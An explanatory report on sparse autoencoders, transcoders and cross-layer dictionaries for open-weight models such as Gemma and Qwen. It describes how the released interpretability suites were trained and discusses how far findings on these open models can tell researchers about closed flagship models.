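# Sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites for open sibling models, and what they tell us about closed flagships

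## What are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and open siblings?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into parts that a person can often name, such as one that is active on Polish surnames or one that is active on words beginning with S. A transcoder has nearly the same structure, but it describes a step of the model's computation rather than its state at one point. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by studying its internals.

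Google DeepMind, the Qwen team and several other groups have trained large sets of these networks on language models whose weights anyone can download, and have released the sets for free. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* is a recent example. The same developers' strongest models are closed, so outsiders can send text and receive answers but cannot inspect the activity in between. It is still unclear how much researchers can learn about the closed models from the open sets, and the answer depends on what they hope to carry over.

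### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

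x_mid = x_pre + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. In this report, an activation is the vector for one token at a given point in the model.

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each property of the text, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and has more features than the space has dimensions. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another in an n-dimensional space, so some features must overlap, and reading one of them picks up interference from others. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token.

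In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions, arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. They said it was very unclear how much of this would hold in real networks. Later theoretical work turned to how the features can be read back. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a purely linear decoder that must work whichever features are active needs a layer whose width grows almost as the square of the number of active features, whereas a nonlinear decoder can suppress interference that is rare and small. This is one reason to use a nonlinear tool to look for features.

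### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, it should be possible to learn the set from many examples. An SAE attempts this with an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation with n entries and f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n. Each entry f_i is the activation of one learned unit, called a latent. Row i of W_enc is the direction along which latent i reads x, and column i of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂, scaled by f_i. The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero. The trained network, viewed as a list of directions, is called a dictionary. A suite is a set of dictionaries released together for many layers or sizes of one model family.

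*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what the dictionary has learned and "feature" for what the model is thought to represent. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also uses "feature" for the learned units. This report follows *Gemma Scope 2*, because a latent may not capture a feature.

Training lowers a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

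The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, S penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the weight of S relative to the error. Early SAEs used the ReLU function for σ, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the L1 norm for S, which is the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty is easy to train with, but it depends on how large the activations are as well as how many latents are active, so it pulls every activation below its proper value.

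ReLU brings a further difficulty, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain with a small model. A latent's input is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false alarms through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also lowers every correct activation. Their remedy is a threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

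Inputs above the threshold pass unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the L0 norm, which counts the active latents, as the sparsity term S. A tiny change in the threshold θ usually does not change the loss, so ordinary training would not adjust the thresholds. They therefore estimate the slope of the average loss with respect to θ from inputs that fall close to the threshold.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses no sparsity penalty. Its TopK function keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is just the squared error and the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly. Plain TopK uses K latents for every token, however simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can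 vary from token to token while the average stays fixed.

Large dictionaries also tend to waste capacity. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could go dead (stop firing altogether) without countermeasures. With them, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

Consider a two-dimensional example in which three latents have the unit directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each used for both encoding and decoding. All biases are zero and every threshold is 1.7. For the activation (1.3, 1.6), the encoder gives 1.3 for latent 1, 1.6 for latent 2, and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06 for latent 3. Only latent 3 passes the threshold, so the reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648), with a squared error of 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064. TopK with K = 1 would give the same result. With plain ReLU and the same weights, all three latents would fire and the reconstruction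 would be (2.536, 3.248), about twice the original activation.

The sparsity penalty can also merge separate features. In the example, latents 1 and 2 could reproduce the activation exactly by firing at 1.3 and 1.6. Under an L0 penalty, the loss would then be 2λ, compared with λ + 0.0064 for latent 3 alone, so latent 3 gives the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.0064. If the model had stored separate features along the two axes, the dictionary would have replaced them with a blend. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition and give the example of a single latent for "red triangle" where the model treats colour and shape independently.

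### Measures of fit, and two common faults

Three numbers recur in the literature:

- L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.
- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for one that does no better than the average. If the average activation in the example above were (0, 0), the FVU for that one token would be 0.0064 / 4.25, or about 0.0015.
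- Delta loss is the rise in the model's error at predicting the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation and the remaining layers run as usual.

FVU weights errors equally in every direction, while delta loss gives more weight to errors that affect later layers. Two dictionaries with the same FVU can therefore differ in delta loss. Good values on all three metrics don't prove that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one latent per token, because it could have a direction for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure.

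Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace one general latent as a dictionary grows. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE from the original Gemma Scope suite that had one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens beginning with a capital "L".

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a narrower latent supplies its direction there. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word supplied the "starts with S" direction instead.

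Absorption follows from the loss. "Short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that folds the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent can keep the reconstruction perfect while firing one latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They then found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not remove it.

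Bussmann and colleagues reduce the problem by training SAEs with nested dictionaries, which they call Matryoshka SAEs. The loss adds up the errors from reconstructing the activation with only the first m₁ latents, then only the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The inner dictionaries are too small to devote a latent to "short" or "Lily", so their general latents still cover those words. Nested training makes the reconstruction slightly worse.

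Exactly which inputs activate a latent depends on the dictionary's size and penalty as well as on the model. When two models are compared, their latents for "starts with S" may therefore activate on different inputs even if both models represent the property in the same way.

### From states to computations

An SAE shows what is present in an activation at one place in the model, but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example with one SAE before an MLP and another after it. An experiment on a single prompt may show that an earlier latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent. It does not show whether English surnames would also drive the later latent, or whether the Polish latent fires without it on other prompts. The MLP's response to a small change depends on everything else in its input, so the strength of the link has to be measured separately for each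 prompt.

A transcoder takes the MLP's place. It has the same form as an SAE, but its target is the MLP's output and not its own input:

TC(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, trained to lower ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty

The direct effect of an earlier latent i on the input of a later latent j at the same token is now i's activation times the dot product of i's decoder direction with j's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Suppose latent 3 of the example above belonged to a transcoder, and a latent in a later layer had encoder direction (1, 0). The dot product would be 0.6, and on this token latent 3 would contribute 2.06 × 0.6 = 1.236 to the later latent's input.

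Researchers can read the fixed factors without running any text through the model. For one latent in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary items would activate it most and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European and mainly Polish surnames. Transcoder latents seemed no harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder latents and in 38 of 50 SAE latents.

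Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder must spend latents on imitating that part. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a direct path from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder:

TC_skip(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

Replacing an MLP's output in the open model Gemma 2 2B with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by 1.60%, while using a skip transcoder raised it by 0.53%. The skip transcoder also scored higher on automatic tests of how well a short description predicts a latent's behaviour. A drawback is that the added path, W_skip, is a full matrix that is not divided into labelled parts, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to later work.

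Single-layer dictionaries have a blind spot in common. Several MLPs in successive layers may build up one feature together, and a feature once written to the residual stream may stay there for many layers. Separate dictionaries then list it again and again. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) deals with this by letting a latent that reads at layer k contribute to the MLP outputs of layer k and of all later layers. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, slightly simplified:

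a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum over all k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) holds the activations of the latents that read from it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ. One latent can now represent a computation that several layers share, which shortens the chain of steps a reader has to follow. This design needs many parameters, because each layer's latents need a separate decoder matrix for that layer and for every later one, which makes 210 matrices for a model of 20 layers.

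A crosscoder applies the same idea to states. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, feed the activations of several layers into one shared set of latents, which must then reconstruct all of those layers:

f(x) = ReLU(the sum over layers ℓ of W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ), plus b_enc)

x̂(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) f(x) + b_dec(ℓ)

Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which three features persist through several layers. SAEs trained layer by layer represent them as 13 separate latents, while an ideal crosscoder needs only three. A latent counts as the same across layers as long as it fires on the same text, even if its direction drifts, and they found that directions do drift substantially. But ordinary crosscoders may not join layers as well as their weights suggest. In *fmxcoders*, a paper on a modified design, a test of functional coherence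 indicates that only one or two layers effectively drive each latent on average.

A crosscoder can also be trained on the activations of two different models for the same text. Each latent then has a direction in both models, and if that direction is nearly zero in one model, the latent marks something that only the other model represents. Lindsey and colleagues called their first results of this kind very preliminary, and they could not make sense of many of the latents. The method requires activations from both models, so only the developer of a closed model can apply it to that model.

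An attribution graph proposes how the features active on a single prompt led to the next word, whereas a list of SAE latents only indicates which features are probably present. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a CLT and add back the reconstruction error at each point, so that the output on that prompt matches the original exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms, and these contributions are the arrows of the graph. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while the graph still accounts for about 80% of the behaviour.

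The graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement model may produce the same output as the real model through different mechanisms. To check, they push the real model's activations along a latent's direction and see whether the downstream changes match the graph. The graph also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

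### Open siblings, flagships and what might carry over

A flagship is a developer's strongest closed model. An open sibling is an open-weight model from a developer that also sells a stronger closed model built with related methods. Google's Gemma models, for example, are open siblings of its closed Gemini models. Siblings may still differ greatly in size, training data and later tuning, and outsiders usually cannot tell by how much. A finding transfers if it was made on one model and is also true of the other. Four different things might transfer, and evidence that one does is often weak evidence that another does.

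The most literal thing to carry over would be the dictionary itself, the matrices of numbers. An encoder built for activations with n entries cannot be multiplied with activations of another length. Even if the lengths match, training from a different random start can place the same features along different directions. Rotating the space in the two-dimensional example by 90 degrees turns the activation (1.3, 1.6) into (−1.6, 1.3). No information is lost, but the old encoder now yields −1.6, 1.3 and 0.08, and no latent fires. Weights can carry over when one model was made by further training the other. McDougall and colleagues started the SAEs for instruction-tuned Gemma models (those trained further to follow instructions and converse) from the SAEs for the corresponding base models (those that have only been through pretraining). They cite earlier findings that most latents survive instruction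 tuning. A flagship and its open sibling are not known to be related in this way.

Two models with different weights can still share a feature, in the sense that both represent the same property, such as "this is a Polish surname", possibly along different directions. To test this, researchers can train a dictionary on each model and compare which texts activate which latents, or train one crosscoder on both models. Because of splitting and absorption, a missing match may mean that the second model lacks the feature, or only that its dictionary has divided the feature differently.

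A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them that produce some behaviour, so showing that two models share a circuit takes more evidence than showing that they share features. Two models could both have features for the words of a title and the letters of its acronym but connect them by different steps. Matching latents would not reveal the difference. To show that the circuits match, researchers would have to intervene on corresponding features in both models and find corresponding effects.

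A finding about methods can carry over from an open model to a closed one even if the two don't share features or circuits. For example, Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders fit better than SAEs on MLP outputs in small models from three open families, Pythia, Llama and Gemma. Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could train TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 small, which is open, and GPT-4, which is closed. Where they ran the same experiment on both models, they report qualitatively similar results. They released the SAEs for GPT-2 small with the paper but only a viewer for GPT-4, so outsiders know the training method and can look at GPT-4's latents but can't run its SAE.

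## Which suites have been released, and how were they made?

Google DeepMind released the first large open suite, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), in August 2024. It was trained on the Gemma 2 models, and its successor covers Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen team published its own suite in May 2026 with a report, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A separate Alibaba group announced another suite the following month. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compares them with earlier suites, including Llama Scope.

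| Suite and trainer | Date | Open models | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Training text | Trainer's closed flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a few layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Gemini |
| Llama Scope (Fudan University) | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama, a public corpus | None |
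| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders; crosscoders; CLTs for 270M and 1B | 16K to 1M | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; conversations for tuned models | Gemini |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen team, Alibaba) | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | Alibaba's in-house pretraining data | Qwen Max |
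| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (Alibaba and Beijing Institute of Technology) | June 2026, announced | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, some layers of 8B, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; residual stream only for 8B | 16K, 65K | FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus | Qwen Max |

Labels such as 2B and 270M in model names give the number of parameters in billions or millions. In the dictionary width column, 16K means 16,384 latents and 1M means about a million.

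Several smaller releases also matter for research on open models. OpenAI published SAEs for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with the paper by Gao and colleagues. Goodfire, an interpretability company that has no flagship language model, released dictionaries for two instruction-tuned Llama models in January 2025. Each dictionary covers a single layer, but one of the models has 70 billion parameters, more than any model in the table. In May 2025 participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open library for drawing attribution graphs, with transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Michael Hanna, who helped write the library, and colleagues later added transcoders for Qwen3 models.

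### The first Gemma Scope

Training a suite of SAEs is largely a problem of moving data. Lieberum and colleagues ran each Gemma 2 model over text and recorded its activations at three sites in a layer. These were the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's last attention matrix mixes them, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP has added to it. The team left out activations from the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, and shuffled the rest in buckets of about a million.

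They then divided all activations from a given site by a fixed number, chosen so that the average squared length was 1. Raw lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers or sites, so without this step, the same penalty weight λ might dominate the loss in one layer and hardly affect it in another. After training, the team folded the scaling into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in unscaled activations.

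An activation of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 four-byte entries, so 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer fill 8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or about 115 terabytes. All sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project took about 20 (a pebibyte is roughly 1.13 petabytes). Lieberum and colleagues kept all this on disk because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings. They estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the language model again to regenerate them. Reading the data was also a bottleneck, because a single SAE on the 9B model needed more than a gibibyte per second. They therefore built servers that let several training runs share the same reads.

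The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. In total, the project used more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, though many of these latents probably overlap. Including versions with different sparsity, there are over 2,000 SAEs.

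The suite has SAEs for every layer and site of the 2B and 9B base models, but for the 27B model it covers only the residual stream at three layers. The only instruction-tuned model it covers is the 9B, also at three layers. It includes transcoders only for the 2B model, so researchers cannot use it to compare circuits across model sizes. For layer 12 of the 2B model, the team trained residual-stream SAEs at seven widths, each double the previous one, which lets researchers see how latents split as the dictionary grows.

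### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Gemma Scope 2 fills most of these gaps. It covers ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five Gemma 3 sizes. Every layer has transcoders, as well as SAEs at the same three sites as before. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each site has four SAEs per layer, covering two widths (16K and 262K) at two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so the SAEs that cover every layer number 188 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 4,512.

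McDougall and colleagues trained a wider range of dictionaries at four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. These dictionaries have targets of 10, 50 or 150 active latents per token, and those on the residual stream have up to a million latents. For one combination of width and sparsity at these layers, the team also trained copies from different random seeds, which researchers can use to check whether a latent appears consistently across training runs.

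The release post recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected layers, with 262K latents and 30 to 60 active per token, for finding features connected with a behaviour. For circuit analysis, it recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, in the version with a skip connection. The narrower 16K dictionaries may be better for circuits, because the analysis can require a very large amount of computation with wide dictionaries and big models.

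### How Google DeepMind trained it

The training method keeps the JumpReLU function but changes the penalties. With an ordinary L0 penalty, λ‖f(x)‖₀, the experimenter does not know in advance how many latents a given λ will leave active, and in the first Gemma Scope the team trained SAEs at a range of values and recorded the results. McDougall and colleagues instead choose a target number of active latents, L*, and penalise departures from it:

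L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2 / L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

Suppose the target is 50 active latents. If 60 or 40 are active, the penalty is λ × (2/50) × 10² = 4λ, and if exactly 50 are active, it is zero. Unlike the ordinary penalty, which only pushes the number down, this one pushes it towards the target from both sides. Its slope, 4λ(‖f(x)‖₀ / L* − 1), depends on the ratio of the actual number to the target. An overshoot of 20% therefore produces the same slope whether the target is 10 or 150, which makes it easier to train thousands of dictionaries with similar settings.

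Another penalty applies to latents with a high frequency, meaning that they fire on a large share of tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that lower-frequency latents tend to be easier to interpret. The method for training the JumpReLU thresholds already estimates how changing a threshold affects the number of active latents. The same estimate works for a single latent's frequency, so the team could penalise high frequencies directly. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

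This makes the dictionaries easier to read, but it also assumes that no feature is very common. If Gemma 3 represents some property on a third of all tokens, no single latent is allowed to stand for it, so the dictionary has to divide the property among narrower latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. Gemma Scope 2 therefore lacks very common latents because of how it was trained, and their absence is weak evidence about whether the model has very common features.

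The team also used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. In Google's announcement, McDougall and colleagues write that this technique resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. They are more cautious in their technical paper, where they list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

A few of the dictionaries went through a further round of training that takes the model's output into account. An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce activations, including parts that may have no effect on the next token. In this extra round, the reconstruction replaces the activation inside Gemma, and the loss includes the KL divergence, a measure of how far Gemma's probabilities for the next token have moved from the originals:

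L = (MSE + α β KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

MSE is the usual reconstruction error. The factor α rescales the KL term, which measures the effect on the output, to the same size as the reconstruction error, and training treats α as a constant. The experimenter chooses β to set the balance between the two terms. With β = 1 they count equally, and with β = 3 the KL term makes up three quarters of the total.

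### Dictionaries for the chat models

Every dictionary for a base Gemma 3 model has a counterpart for the instruction-tuned version. To make these counterparts, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public conversation datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They had the matching Gemma model write the replies, so that the text would resemble what the model produces when people use it. They then continued training the base model's dictionary on activations from these conversations.

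Continued training is faster than starting from scratch and keeps the number of active latents steadier. It also keeps the numbering, so researchers can see how the direction of, say, latent 500 changed between the base and chat dictionaries. But a chat dictionary that starts from the base model's latents may keep some of them where a dictionary trained from scratch would have learned different ones, so comparing the base and chat dictionaries may understate what instruction tuning added. Researchers could test this by training a chat dictionary from a random start and looking for latents that the released one lacks.

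### Dictionaries that span several layers

Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders trained jointly on the residual stream at the four selected layers. They are weakly causal, meaning each latent reads from a single layer and can reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Without this restriction, a latent could use information from a late layer to describe an earlier one, which would mislead researchers studying the model's computations.

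Training such dictionaries from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the team assembled starting points from the finished single-layer SAEs. They took the front portion of each SAE's dictionary, where Matryoshka training places the more general latents. Joining several of these portions produced duplicates, because latents in different layers often stood for roughly the same concept. The team therefore worked through the layers from earliest to latest, and whenever they picked a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers to leave room for new concepts. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.

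An assembled dictionary has too many active latents at first, so training began with a high target for their number, based on the sum over the single-layer dictionaries, and lowered it to the final value over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder the team tracked, the decoder directions ended training fairly close to where they started. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents approximate what a multi-layer dictionary needs to learn. It could also mean that training tends to stay near its starting point. Training a crosscoder from a random start would help distinguish these explanations.

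The team used the same procedure for the cross-layer transcoders, but only the 270M and 1B models have them. The likely reason is cost. A CLT for a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. If each layer has m latents and each activation has n entries, the decoders together contain

m × n × L(L + 1) / 2

numbers. The table below applies this formula to three Gemma 3 models, with 16,384 latents in every layer, the width of the narrowest single-layer dictionaries. The sizes are illustrative and are not those of the released CLTs.

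| Model | Layers (L) | Entries per activation (n) | Decoder matrices | Decoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 640 | 171 | 1.8 billion |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 351 | 6.6 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 1,953 | 172 billion |

At this width, a CLT for the 27B model would have more than six times as many parameters as the model itself. Computation would also grow with the square of the number of layers if every latent were used. McDougall and colleagues use code that skips inactive latents, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The full matrices still have to fit in memory, so the team had to spread them across many chips.

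For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, researchers who want attribution graphs must therefore use single-layer transcoders. On the 1B model, McDougall and colleagues found that CLTs give smaller graphs than single-layer transcoders because fewer latents account for the same share of the influence on the output. The open models closest in size to a flagship thus lack CLTs, which give the most compact graphs.

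The suite required about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and the team trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. Google said that, to its knowledge, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. In the release post, the team also said it has since deprioritized fundamental SAE research, although it still hopes others will find the suite useful.

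### Qwen-Scope

The Qwen team's suite, Qwen-Scope, has only SAEs, all of which read the residual stream. They come in 14 groups, two for each of seven models, and each group has one SAE for every layer of its model. The seven models have 272 layers in total, so there are 544 SAEs.

| Qwen-Scope models | Version | Latents per SAE | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3.5 2B | Base | 32K | 50 or 100 |
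| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B | Base | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Instruction-tuned | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Base, mixture of experts | 32K | 50 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Base, mixture of experts | 128K | 100 |

Deng and colleagues use the TopK function where Google DeepMind uses JumpReLU, so every token has the same number of active latents. To prevent dead latents, they add the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced, and they report that almost all of the released SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents. They also exclude activations with extremely large values, which in the Qwen3 1.7B and 8B models occur mostly on the first token of a text. The SAEs may therefore reconstruct those activations badly.

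Unlike Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope includes mixture-of-experts models, as all Gemma 3 models are dense. In a dense model, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The name 30B-A3B means that the model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

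The experts add their output to an ordinary residual stream, so an SAE can read that stream as in a dense model. It shows what the model represents after a layer, but not which experts contributed or why the router chose them. Answering those questions would require transcoders for the individual experts and some account of the router, and Qwen-Scope has neither. The wider SAEs for these models have 100 active latents and the narrower ones have 50, so if the wider SAEs do better on a test, the cause could be either the width or the number of active latents.

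Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models. The seventh, Qwen3.5 27B, is a tuned model, and the suite has no SAEs for its base version. Qwen-Scope alone therefore can't be used to compare a base model with its tuned version, which is easy to do with Gemma Scope 2. Most of Deng and colleagues' report is about uses of the SAEs, such as reducing unwanted switches between languages, and a smaller share of it covers how they were trained than in Google's two papers.

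The release terms also differ. Google licensed both of its suites under CC-BY-4.0, which permits nearly any use as long as the user gives credit. Deng and colleagues prohibit using interpretability tools to produce harmful content, or to "interfere with model capabilities" for purposes other than scientific research.

He and colleagues at Alibaba trained SAEs to cover what Qwen-Scope leaves out. They used instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which they considered closer to what people use in practice. For the 1.7B and 4B models, the SAEs cover all three sites in every layer. For the 8B model, they cover only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8, out of 36. Training used 14 GPUs and 5 to 9 billion tokens per model, a modest scale compared with Google's. The weights were not yet public when the paper appeared, but He and colleagues promised to release them "in the coming months".

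The training text here consists of educational web pages, even though the models are tuned for conversation. Google DeepMind trained its dictionaries for chat-tuned models on conversations. Features that matter mainly in dialogue, such as one for declining a request, are probably rarer in web pages than in chat logs. The web pages evidently contained enough examples for some purposes, since He and colleagues found a latent that makes the model refuse more often when they add its direction.

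### What a developer can add

A developer's main advantage is its own pretraining data. An SAE can learn a direction only if that direction appears in its training activations, and it will give a latent to a rare property only if the property appears often enough. A model may have learned about minor languages, unusual programming languages or specialist documents that are scarce in a public corpus. By training the SAE on the model's original mixture of text, the developer can include this material in about the same proportions as in pretraining.

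Google DeepMind and the Qwen team both used this advantage, while Llama Scope relied on SlimPajama. Google's match was imperfect at first, because Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs for Gemma 2 on Gemma 1's text distribution. Gemma Scope 2 used Gemma 3's own distribution, but only the text. The Gemma 3 models above 1B also accept images, so the dictionaries may lack features that respond mainly to images.

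Training on private data may produce a dictionary that fits the model better, but outsiders cannot repeat the training or examine the text behind a latent. He et al., who work at Alibaba, cite this drawback as a reason for choosing FineWeb-Edu over the data that Qwen-Scope used. No suite in the table includes two dictionaries that differ only in their training text, a comparison that would show how much private data improves the fit.

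Developers also have the necessary storage and chips. Few university groups could store 110 petabytes of activations. A group can save space by generating activations during training, but it must then rerun the language model for each new experiment. Developers could also run the same training on their closed models and release a matching dictionary, or at least report how many latents the open and closed models share. None of the suites in the table includes such a dictionary or comparison, so any link between the open models and the flagships must be based on other evidence, starting with what the developers say about how they made the models.

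### How the open models relate to the closed ones

Google describes Gemma's relationship to Gemini most clearly in *Gemma* (2024), its report on the first generation of Gemma models. Google says it built them from the research and technology behind Gemini, with architectures, data and training recipes "inspired by the Gemini model family". This supports calling Gemma an open sibling of Gemini, but it does not mean that any Gemma model is a smaller copy of a Gemini model, or specify how much of the data or design the two families share.

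*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) states that Google trained the Gemma 3 models with distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) says Google used distillation in both pretraining and later tuning. The abstract of Google's report does not name the teacher. A Gemini model is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

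Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Distillation typically has the student match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens:

L = −Σ_v p_teacher(v) log p_student(v)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 and "Kraków" 0.1 at some point in a text, the student learns both probabilities, even if the text continues with "Warsaw". It therefore learns some of the teacher's uncertainty as well as the right answer.

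This loss compares only outputs, so two students could reach the same loss with different internal directions, or even different steps of computation, as long as their probabilities agreed. Distillation gives some reason to expect that the student represents the distinctions the teacher's outputs depend on, since it could hardly match the teacher otherwise. It gives only weak reason to expect the same circuits, and none to expect the same directions. If the teacher was a Gemini model, the case for shared features is therefore somewhat stronger.

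The Gemma Team also reports that the instruction-tuned 27B model is comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks. But two models can reach similar scores in different ways, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old flagship. A table in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) dates Gemma 3 27B to March 2025 and includes Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship of September 2026. Any finding about Gemma 3 would have to hold across this gap in time, as well as a gap in size, to apply to Argon.

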